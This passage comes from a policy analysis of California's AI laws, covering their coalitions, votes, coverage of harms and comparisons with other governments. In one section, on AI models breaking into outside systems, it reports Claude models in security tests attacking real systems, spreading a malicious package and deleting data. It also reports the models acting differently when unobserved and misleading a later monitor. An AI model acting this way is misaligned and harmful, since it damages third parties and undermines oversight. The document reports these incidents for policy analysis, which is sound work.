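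## Who sponsored, opposed and voted for the bills

No supporter of the automated-decision bills seems to have tried to combine them with a frontier safety bill, though supporters might have gained by doing so. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organization that proposes the bill and helps its author pass it, so the sponsors are a good indication of where each bill came from.

| Bill | Sponsors and main supporters | Main opponents | Votes, with the text voted on |
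|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Sponsors: Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice. Also labor organizations and some tech companies | Chamber of Progress, other industry associations, Google, Meta | Assembly 48–16 on the final text; the Senate passed it a day later |
| AB 2930 (2024) | TechEquity | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and nearly 100 companies in many industries | Assembly 50–14 on the broad May text; no floor vote on the employment-only text |
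| SB 53 (2025) | Sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project. Also Anthropic, labor and AI safety groups | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group; three more business groups unless amended | Senate 37–0 on an early text; Assembly privacy committee 10–0 in July and 12–1 on the narrower September text |
| SB 7 (2025) | Unions | Republican legislators | Assembly privacy committee 9–4 in July, before late cuts |
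| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Sponsors: SEIU California (a service workers' union) and TechEquity Action. Also other unions, civil rights, privacy and consumer groups | Business groups, hospitals, banks, insurers, the state courts | Assembly 50–16 on a text with outside audits; no Senate floor vote on any version |
| SB 947 (2026) | Sponsors: California Federation of Labor Unions, Teamsters. Also the Electronic Frontier Foundation | Corporate lobbyists, by the unions' account | Both houses passed the final text |

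### Where the coalitions overlapped

The frontier and automated-decision bills shared more opponents than sponsors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named five business groups that opposed SB 53 outright or unless Wiener amended it: the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, CalChamber, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. A September 2025 analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses also lists all five as opponents of AB 1018.

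AB 1018 had many other opponents, including dentists, mortgage lenders, Los Angeles County, the University of California and the College Board. The bill regulated anyone who used software to make important decisions about people, so it worried organizations that don't build AI. SB 53, by contrast, puts most of its duties on a few companies.

The bills' supporters also overlapped somewhat. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, sponsored both frontier bills and supported AB 1018. Labor organizations supported SB 1047, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, and they also supported SB 53, which gives labor representatives three of the 14 seats on the consortium that will plan the state's public computing cluster. The AB 1018 list includes neither of SB 53's other two sponsors and no AI company.

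A few researchers thought catastrophic risk was taking attention away from discrimination. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research institute told KQED that SB 1047 showed lawmakers focusing too much on existential risk and too little on preventing specific forms of discrimination. A year later, LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* quoted Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has audited algorithms for bias, as disappointed that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time". Neither researcher accused frontier safety groups of keeping discrimination out of their bills. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, by contrast, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress just after AB 2930 failed.

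### AB 2930 and SB 1047 in August 2024

Lawmakers amended both bills on August 15, 2024, when each cleared an appropriations committee. The changes to SB 1047 followed talks with industry, according to Tech Policy Press. They removed a proposed regulator, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before harm had occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". These changes weakened enforcement but kept the bill's focus on catastrophic harm.

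The Senate Appropriations Committee passed AB 2930 by a vote of 4–2 but limited it to employment, removing housing, finance, insurance and health care. The Civil Rights Council and the privacy agency were already writing rules that covered employment, so California needed that part of the bill least. It isn't clear whether cost, lobbying or the pending rules led the committee to narrow the bill.

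Bauer-Kahan then gave up on the bill for the year. On August 28, senators voted 31–9 in a procedural vote to waive a joint rule and amended the bill again, according to Plural. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the Senate moved it to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned on August 31. KQED reports that Bauer-Kahan pulled the bill because it had been narrowed to employment, and that she planned a stronger one for the next year. This fits the earlier reading that Umberg's request was a formality.

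The Assembly gave the two bills almost the same support, voting 50–14 for the broad version of AB 2930 and 48–16 for the final version of SB 1047. These votes do not show that legislators cared about catastrophe but not discrimination. AB 2930 failed in the Senate after a seven-member committee removed most of it, and the full Senate never voted on it.

Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, saw the bills as parts of a single program. He met the legislators who introduced SB 1047, AB 2930 and a third bill on labeling AI-generated content, and told CalMatters that the three together would do most of what the EU's AI Act does. He wanted to bring California's law closer to Europe's, and apparently saw no need for a single bill to do that.

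### SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement

The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is poor evidence of support for the law Newsom signed. Senators voted in the spring of 2025, before Li's group had published the final report that the bill was later meant to implement. Bauer-Kahan's committee approved a July version that still required outside audits. The Assembly then amended the bill so heavily that Assembly rules required it to return to her committee, as she explained at the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee passed the narrower text 12–1 on September 11.

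The amendments dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, blocked new local rules on frontier models, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

That last change helps explain why the law did not require OpenAI to report its models' 2026 hack. Wiener called the gap a mistake, but the amendment history suggests it was at least partly a concession. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening of SB 53 to tech industry lobbying.

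In return, SB 53 gained the support of Anthropic, a company it would regulate. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047. After the August 2024 amendments to that bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes' *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly*. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later. It probably gave up little by doing so, because the major developers already published safety frameworks and the law would require its competitors to publish them too.

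The endorsement made it harder for other companies to argue that no developer could accept the bill. It is much less certain that it changed Newsom's mind, since the bill that reached him was also far less demanding than the one he had vetoed.

Republicans opposed the automated-decision bills more than SB 53, the frontier safety bill. Bauer-Kahan's committee voted on SB 7 and SB 53 at the same hearing on July 16, 2025. Its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) show that all four Republicans voted against SB 7, while one of them, Diane Dixon, voted for SB 53 and the other three did not vote on it. All four had voted against AB 1018 on the Assembly floor in June. Two weeks before the July hearing, Dixon and two other Republicans, including Macedo, had voted for SB 53 in the judiciary committee, which passed it 12–0, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025). A bill that placed no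 requirements on ordinary employers was easier for them to accept, although Macedo cast the only vote against it in September.

### AB 1018's two years in the Senate

The Assembly passed AB 1018 on June 2, 2025, 50–16. The version it passed still included developer evaluations, opt-outs and outside audits. The bill then passed two Senate committees, 11–2 in Judiciary and 5–2 in Appropriations.

By September AB 1018 had more than 70 opponents. Gordon told CalMatters that she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill it in one week than had ever worked against another AI bill. TechNet, whose members include Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, ran video advertisements. Hospitals argued that the bill would harm patient care, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that it would impose costs outside California.

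The state's courts were among the most damaging opponents. The Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) estimated that compliance would cost the courts $200 million to $300 million a year. The council warned that without that money, judges might lose the software that helps them decide whom to release before trial, and low-income drivers might lose an online tool for reducing traffic fines. It wanted the Legislature to exempt the courts and the developers of their tools.

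These estimates deserve some skepticism because the agencies disagreed about what they would have to count. The Department of Technology had reported in May 2025 that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, yet legislative staff thought the bill might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The corrections department reported that it used no automated decision systems, then listed several risk assessment tools that the bill might cover. The State Water Board worried that the bill might cover Excel workbooks. Some costs would certainly have been real, but a good part of the total reflected uncertainty about which systems met the bill's definition.

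Senators tried to reduce opposition on September 5 by exempting generative AI, adding other exceptions and easing record-keeping. A week later Bauer-Kahan paused the bill to continue talks with stakeholders and the governor's office. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the tech industry's concerns helped stop it. Gordon thought the bill could have passed and that its supporters chose to wait to work with Newsom. Both accounts may be right, since Newsom could still have vetoed the bill if the Senate had passed it. He vetoed SB 7 a month after the pause.

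The version of AB 1018 that the Senate revived on August 21, 2026, no longer included impact assessments or audits. It gave deployers 30 days instead of five to send certain notices and made accommodations for health care companies under federal privacy law. The Orange County Business Council called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill.

CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) explains why the concessions achieved so little. CalChamber objected mainly that the bill covered software that assists people in making decisions, when business groups wanted it to cover only software that replaces them. It also objected to the cost of the notices and the rights to correct information and appeal, which by then made up most of the bill. Its other complaints were that the Attorney General would not have sole power to enforce the bill and that companies would not get 60 days to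 fix violations. Bauer-Kahan granted versions of these last two requests in the August 28 amendments, but to satisfy the first two she would have had to give up nearly everything else in the bill.

Because the state constitution requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before a final vote, those amendments also meant that both houses would have had to approve the new text on August 31, the last day of the session.

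The Senate never held a final vote on AB 1018. The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* is from August 30, when the Senate placed the bill on its list for that vote. The bill does not appear in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), which records what happened to Assembly bills on August 31 and September 1. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* confirms that the bill missed the deadline and is dead. It needed the votes of 21 of the 40 senators, but without a roll call, outsiders cannot tell whether it lacked support or whether Senate leaders or the bill's author decided not to bring it to a vote.

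### SB 947 and union pressure on Newsom

The workplace bills followed a different path because their union sponsors focused on a narrow subject and could pressure the governor directly. The bills also lost major provisions. In September 2025 McNerney removed two protections from SB 7: a worker's right to appeal an automated decision and a ban on using software to predict workers' political beliefs or emotional state. Newsom still vetoed the bill.

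SB 947 left out SB 7's advance notice requirement. As it moved through the Legislature in 2026, it also lost workers' right to sue, its coverage of contractors and, for the second year in a row, an appeals process, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Dropping contractors excludes many gig workers, such as drivers who find work through an app. Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the state labor federation, said the bill should have been stronger.

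The unions' campaign began in February 2026, after the SB 7 veto. Leaders of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, joined the state federation and union leaders from other states and tied their support for a presidential run by Newsom to AI regulation. In September, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler wrote to Newsom that the nine bills were "a floor". After he signed seven of them, an AFL-CIO spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement, Johnson reports.

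The campaign probably helped narrow bills become law, though it is hard to say how much. Newsom had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before, but the bills had also changed since then. SB 947 dropped the parts of SB 7 that he had criticized most. AB 1331 had failed in 2025, when it restricted surveillance in break rooms as well as more private spaces, and unions described the 2026 law as a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Despite the same pressure, Newsom vetoed two of the nine bills, both meant to protect health care workers.

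A large union sponsored AB 1018 and the state labor federation supported it, but the bill died in the Senate a month before Newsom made his decisions, so pressure on him couldn't help it. By then the unions could only influence bills about work, such as those in a September 30 statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

### Politics and the original separation

Lobbying and bargaining explain fairly well which bills survived, but much less about why the bills were separate to begin with. AB 2930 and SB 1047 already had different authors and subjects before opponents started to cut them back. Business groups asked for narrower definitions, fewer notices and lower penalties, but they are not known to have asked for discrimination and catastrophic risk to be kept in separate laws.

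Sponsorship is a more plausible cause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted a law about catastrophic risks, and unions wanted laws about work. If each organization finds its own legislator to carry a bill, the Legislature ends up with separate bills even though nobody decided to separate the subjects. The same groups also tend to come back, apparently out of habit as well as coalition politics. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned for SB 53, and TechEquity lobbied for AB 2930 before its sister organization sponsored AB 1018.

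Committee assignments don't explain the division between the broad bills, because the same committees reviewed bills on both subjects. In 2024 the Assembly privacy committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee considered both SB 1047 and AB 2930. In 2025 the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees both approved AB 1018 and SB 53. Only the No Robo Bosses bills, which also went through labor committees, fit the idea that the Legislature's structure kept the subjects apart.

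Wiener and Bauer-Kahan each voted for the other's bill, which suggests that they did not lead rival camps. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025, but so did every other Democrat on the committee, so his vote is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Bauer-Kahan's conduct is more informative. She voted for SB 53 both times it came before her privacy committee, and as chair she could have asked Wiener to add a duty to test for bias. If she did, the bill shows no sign of it. She may have thought AB 1018 was a better place for that duty, or she may have respected another author's bill. Either way, she helped pass a frontier AI law that does not address discrimination, a day before she paused her own bill.

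Bargaining sometimes split a subject between bills. McNerney removed SB 7's ban on predicting workers' emotional state, which had endangered the bill. A similar ban returned in 2026 as a separate bill, AB 1883, which Newsom signed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Rindala Alajaji welcomed both AB 1883 and SB 947 in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026). But both laws are about the workplace, and there is no comparable case of someone removing discrimination provisions from a frontier bill to save it.

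The exemption for generative AI in AB 1018 comes closest to showing that bargaining separated frontier AI safety from automated decisions. Before the exemption was added on September 5, 2025, the bill might have made frontier companies responsible for bias in the systems that businesses built on their models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes the exemption as part of a general narrowing of the bill, and CalMatters noted that it could spare the major AI companies. It could also have saved the state money, because the Department of Finance had warned that the bill might cover its own trial of generative AI for analyzing bills, and the state's health agencies had raised similar concerns. SB 53 was last amended the same day, probably because of the deadline for floor amendments rather than a trade between the two bills. Bargaining over AB 1018 did move the boundary between the two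 subjects, but only a year and a half after the Legislature had started to consider them in separate bills.

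## How the laws apply to specific harms

SB 53, SB 947 and the agency rules have different authors and definitions, but together they might cover most of the harms people worry about. The table applies them to four cases: a biased hiring tool, a model that reveals personal information, an automated dismissal, and a series of real break-ins by AI models.

| Case | Law that applies | Who has duties | Who enforces it |
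|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Civil Rights Council rules | Employer, sometimes the vendor | Civil Rights Department; applicants can sue |
| | ADMT rules (from January 2027), without real human review | Employer, if the privacy law covers it | CPPA, Attorney General |
| | SB 947 (from July 2027), arguably | Employer | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
| Personal information revealed | State privacy act | AI company | CPPA, Attorney General |
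| Automated dismissal | SB 947 (from July 2027) | Employer | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
| | ADMT rules (from January 2027), without real human review | Employer, if the privacy law covers it | CPPA, Attorney General |
| | Civil Rights Council rules, if the dismissal discriminates | Employer, sometimes the vendor | Civil Rights Department; workers can sue |
| Break-ins during tests | Probably no duty to report under SB 53 | None | None |

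### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a vendor's hiring product, built on a frontier model, selects 480 of 1,000 applicants from one protected group and 300 of 1,000 from another. The ratio of the second group's selection rate to the first's is 0.625. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disproportionately excludes a group. To reach 0.8, the product would have had to select 384 applicants from the second group.

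A low ratio between two groups' selection rates doesn't prove illegal discrimination. If each group had only ten applicants, selecting five from one and three from the other would give a ratio of 0.6, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, luck is not a plausible explanation, and the employer would need a good job-related justification.

The Civil Rights Council's rules make the employer, and sometimes the vendor, liable if the employer has no such justification. If no qualified human reviews the scores, the CPPA's ADMT rules also require the employer to provide notice and an explanation. The employer is exempt from offering an opt-out only if the software doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so it could lose that exemption with a ratio of 0.625.

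SB 947's detailed rules cover only discipline and dismissal, but one general clause may help job applicants. It prohibits employers from using an ADS to violate any employment or civil rights law, without mentioning dismissal. If the clause is read literally, an employer whose hiring software illegally discriminates also violates SB 947 and owes $500 per violation. A court might read it more narrowly, since most of the law concerns people who already have the job. Even on the broad reading, the clause mainly lets the Labor Commissioner enforce existing rules alongside their current enforcers.

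SB 53 would not apply even if the losses exceeded its $1 billion threshold for property damage. If 12,000 people each lost $100,000 in wages, for example, the total would be $1.2 billion. With a gap of 18 percentage points between the selection rates, the product would have to screen about 67,000 applicants from the second group to deprive 12,000 of them of a job, so the losses would probably involve many employers.

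However, the applicants would have to show that they lost property. California courts treat earned wages as property, but these applicants never did the work. They would also have to show that thousands of rejections by different employers were a single incident. Even if a court accepted both arguments, SB 53 would exclude the case, because ranking applicants unfairly is not on its list of conduct.

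If a frontier model, acting without meaningful human oversight, tricked 12,000 people out of $100,000 each in one incident, the harm could qualify as catastrophic because that list includes theft by false pretense. The number of victims and the amount of money are the same as in the hiring case.

Extending SB 53 to cover the hiring case would do little for the rejected applicants, because the law doesn't compensate victims. Discrimination law is much more useful to them, but it generally doesn't require the AI company to test its model for bias or share the results with the vendor.

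Applicants have less protection if the software is unfair without being discriminatory. Suppose it rejects people because their résumés use an unusual layout. Discrimination law helps only if the layout is linked to a protected group. The ADMT rules would give applicants an explanation unless a qualified recruiter reviewed each score. AB 1018 would have let many of them correct errors and appeal.

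### A model that reveals personal information

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a neighbor, and it answers with a phone number and a medical diagnosis from its training data. The automated-decision measures don't apply, because nobody is using the model to decide anything about the neighbor. SB 53 doesn't apply either, because revealing the information isn't among the conduct it lists and the neighbor has lost no property in the usual sense.

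The state privacy act applies to an AI company that meets its size thresholds. Because the act covers personal information stored in an AI model, a consumer could ask the company to delete it. But the right to delete covered only information that a business had collected from the consumer. That left out much of the data used to train AI, which developers get from websites and other companies rather than from the people it describes.

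SB 923, a 2026 law, extends consumers' right to deletion to information that a business has collected *about* them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). WilmerHale presents the change as part of a general tightening of deletion rules for data brokers and other businesses. Although the law is not specific to AI, it may be one of the more important privacy changes for AI developers.

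The right still has serious limits. The phone number might be exempt as publicly available information if it came from a public web page. Deletion is also difficult because a developer can't easily find and remove one person's details from a model's weights. A company may prefer to add a filter that blocks the answer, but it isn't clear whether that would satisfy a deletion request. The neighbor would mostly have to rely on the CPPA or the Attorney General to enforce the right, since the act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

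This case is unusual because an everyday harm creates duties for the company that trained the model. But the neighbor can use the right only after learning that the model contains the information. The CPPA's final rules also usually don't require the company to assess the risk before training.

### An automated dismissal

Suppose a warehouse uses software to rank its packers by speed, and the manager fires almost everyone the software recommends firing. As of December 2026, the Civil Rights Council's rules help these workers only if the dismissals are discriminatory. The ADMT duties begin in January 2027, and the duties under SB 947 begin that July.

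In this case the measures overlap more than they leave gaps. SB 947 exempts employers from giving substantially similar notices required by other state laws, but not from following the CPPA's rules (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Most large private employers must follow those rules, so the exemption gives them limited relief. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes SB 947's obligations as layered on top of existing regulations.

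How much an employer must do depends on how a person reviews the software's recommendation. A manager who checks only the software's record of a packer's speed can satisfy SB 947 but not the CPPA's stricter standard. The employer would then have to notify workers before using their data for these decisions and again when it fires someone. If the manager also considers supervisors' evaluations and has real authority to reject the recommendation, the employer avoids the CPPA's ADMT duties. It must still give the SB 947 notice if it relied primarily on the software.

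The overlap has some value because the two measures cover different employers. SB 947 applies to state and local government and to private employers of any size, while the CPPA's rules cover only businesses that meet the privacy act's thresholds. A city employee or someone who works for a small shop therefore has rights only under SB 947. Some aircraft and defense work is exempt where federal law or a federal contract requires the software or makes it reasonably necessary.

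SB 947's civil penalties are small. If each dismissal counts as one violation, an employer that illegally fires 1,000 people owes $500,000, half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Public enforcers can also ask a court for punitive damages.

All of SB 947's duties fall on the employer, even if the ranking software runs on a frontier model. This makes sense for notice and human review, because the AI company doesn't know whom the warehouse is firing. It makes less sense for defects in the model, which a manager is unlikely to find by checking the software's output against the software's own data.

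### AI models that broke into outside systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

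SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents has no exemption for internal tests, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so any deadline for the earliest break-in, which happened in January 2026, would run from August, when Anthropic found it.

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and Anthropic describes neither. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-ins could meet the conduct part of that definition, since SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But Anthropic describes nothing close to the definition's thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

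The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out because it doesn't require actual harm. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit such deception probably doesn't apply, because Anthropic's partner designed these tests to measure hacking.

There is some evidence that Mythos 5 met the definition. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real internet more obvious, the model usually continued its attack unless the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic later ran a new monitoring system on the record of the incident, and the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

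The evidence against is stronger. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and it attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task. Misleading a monitor that the company tested only after the incidents is also quite different from trying to defeat one during an attack. So the incidents probably don't meet any of the four definitions. Pho reports that California officials reached the same conclusion about OpenAI's similar break-in.

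A reporting rule that depends on whether a model was deceptive has a practical weakness because the developer has most of the evidence and makes the first judgment. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

Of the four cases, this one is the closest to SB 53's purpose, but the law probably doesn't require a report. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

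### The two audit laws

In September 2026 Newsom signed the two bills on outside audits of AI, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 and McNerney's SB 813. They apply to AI in general and could do more than any other California measure to connect frontier safety with discrimination and privacy.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not review their own work or assign someone who recently had a major role in the same subject at the audited company. They must describe any problems they find and anything they could not examine. The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

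SB 813 creates a higher status for some auditors. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. The company being assessed can pay the IVO, but the payment can't depend on the result. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit done under the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

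Neither law names particular harms. Both define a covered AI audit, in the same words, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are "necessary for compliance with state law". This could cover a check on whether a frontier developer follows its published safety framework, as SB 53 requires, and probably also a check on an employer's procedures for preventing discrimination. The definition fits tests of the model itself less well, because measuring whether a model can help design a pathogen, for instance, doesn't assess anyone's internal controls.

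The two audit laws create a shared system, including one agency, one registry and one definition of an audit, but they require very little auditing. Neither SB 53 nor SB 947 requires an outside audit. The clearest new audit mandate is in SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots used by children and belongs to neither group of measures. Newsom signed it a day after the two audit laws.

Lawmakers had tried to go further and require audits. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists audit requirements in earlier versions of SB 53, AB 1018 and several other bills, including one on biased AI in health care. None of these requirements had become law by then. CalChamber and other business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards, and the staff inferred that this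 was the main obstacle.

That inference seems too generous to the opponents, who also objected to the bills' cost. CalChamber also opposed SB 813 unless McNerney amended it, even though the bill was partly meant to supply the missing standards. Still, the staff had noticed that the same provision kept failing in both groups of bills, and the two legislators announced a joint solution. This is a rare case in which lawmakers treated frontier safety and automated decisions as sharing a problem.

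The system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) may still end up mostly serving frontier safety. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), current proposals would mainly have IVOs assess catastrophic risk at frontier companies. SB 813 isn't limited in this way, but its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency has to consult labor and consumer groups only "as appropriate".

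Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to assess particular uses of AI. They note that one model may both screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the first use may need an independent evaluation. They also argue that a finding about one use shouldn't automatically apply to another. In the hiring case, the employer would therefore learn little about whether the vendor's product is biased from a favorable report on the frontier model. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and so have an interest in a broad role for evaluators, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

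### Which gaps are real

Another California law covers some of the harms that SB 53 leaves out, and some duties reasonably belong to the deployer. Many of these omissions are therefore not gaps in California law as a whole.

| What is missing | Assessment |
|---|---|
| SB 53 doesn't cover biased hiring | Covered by another law: discrimination law makes the employer liable |
| SB 53 doesn't cover revealed personal information | Partly covered by another law: people can request deletion, except of much public information |
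| The AI company has no duties when an employer fires someone | Duty of the deployer alone: the employer makes the decision and can arrange human review |
| AI companies usually don't have to test general-purpose models for bias or share the results | True gap |
| AI companies usually don't have to check before release whether general-purpose models reveal personal information | True gap |
| Applicants often can't contest an arbitrary rejection that isn't discriminatory | True gap where a qualified human reviewed it |
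| Developers probably don't have to report serious break-ins that injure nobody | True gap |

The two gaps in testing lie between frontier safety and the other measures. A combined law might have closed them, for example by adding bias and privacy to the transparency reports that SB 53 already requires. The gap in incident reporting lies entirely within frontier safety, so a broader law with the same definition of a critical safety incident probably still wouldn't require developers to report the break-ins.

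Gaps in the laws are weak evidence of motive, partly because they arose in different ways. The privacy agency removed most of its duties on AI training after months of pressure. Applicants lack a broader right to appeal because AB 1018 died, though its author wanted them to have one. Wiener called the gap in incident reporting a mistake, but the Legislature had narrowed the definition while making concessions to opponents. The final text doesn't show whether lawmakers made a deliberate concession, failed to foresee its effects, or both.

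SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" inconsistently. The section on reporting counts unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while the section on whistleblowers also counts access that leads to property damage. Lawmakers may have wanted employees to be able to raise concerns about more incidents than companies must report, or someone may have amended one definition and forgotten to change the other.

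## How other governments divided the same subject

If governments with different politics also regulate catastrophic risk and discrimination separately, California's coalitions can't fully explain the separation. A single statute elsewhere that covers both would show that separate laws aren't necessary.

| Government | Catastrophic risk from AI models | Discrimination and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
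| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Same act, rules for high-risk uses |
| China | Mostly non-binding guidance | Binding checks before the release of public generative AI services |
| Colorado | No law | 2024 law, replaced in 2026 before it took effect |
| New York | RAISE Act (2025) | No broad state law for private companies; a New York City law on hiring software |
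| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | Separate employment law, in effect since January 2026 |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act (pending) | Left mostly to the states |

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two main parts. One regulates AI according to its use. Software for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions generally counts as high-risk, so the company that makes it must check its data for bias and design it so that a person can oversee it. The other covers general-purpose models, and developers of those that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

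In the hiring example, the vendor and the employer would have duties under the high-risk rules, and the AI company would have duties under the model rules. The Act also connects the two sets of rules by requiring the maker of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that build the model into their own products, as Kalkar and colleagues note. California's privacy agency proposed a similar duty in 2023 but later dropped most of it. The EU duty doesn't specifically require the AI company to test its model for bias in hiring, so even the combined law only partly closes that gap.

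The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which in EU law include freedom from discrimination. But the risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) that this requirement excludes large-scale discrimination, because much less advanced models can also cause it. They think the definition is too narrow, since one biased model behind many products could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that the largest online platforms must address.

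The EU's code of practice, which AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the model rules, is narrower still. It singles out four risks, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. All but manipulation are also on SB 53's list. An early draft of the code included large-scale discrimination, but the drafters made it optional in March 2025, a few weeks before California's privacy board dropped most of its duties on AI training. Companies that follow the final code must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

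The EU put both subjects in one statute but still gave model developers most of the responsibility for catastrophe, and the companies that build and use particular products most of it for discrimination. This is fairly good evidence that the division of duties has some basis in the subject itself and isn't just a product of Sacramento politics. It is also evidence that the division doesn't require separate statutes.

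Timing helps explain why the EU has only one law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about risky uses, and legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT came out, so they could add rules for general-purpose models. California's AB 331 died at the end of January 2024. The next month, Wiener introduced SB 1047 and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930. Legislators could still have merged the two, but neither bill had been under negotiation for long, unlike the AI Act. Institutional habit can therefore lead to one law or several, depending on which bills are already under way.

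China's approach is nearly the reverse of California's. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Zhang and colleagues report that companies must show, among other things, that their models avoid discrimination and uphold "core socialist values". China addresses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control mainly in non-binding guidance. It isn't clear how much these rules reduce bias in practice, but a government evidently can hold the provider of a general-purpose model responsible for discrimination before release, so technical limits didn't force California to leave out such a requirement.

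### Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, was the kind of broad law Bauer-Kahan wanted for California. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions and placed duties on developers and deployers. It had no rules on catastrophic risk, and Colorado has not passed a separate frontier law.

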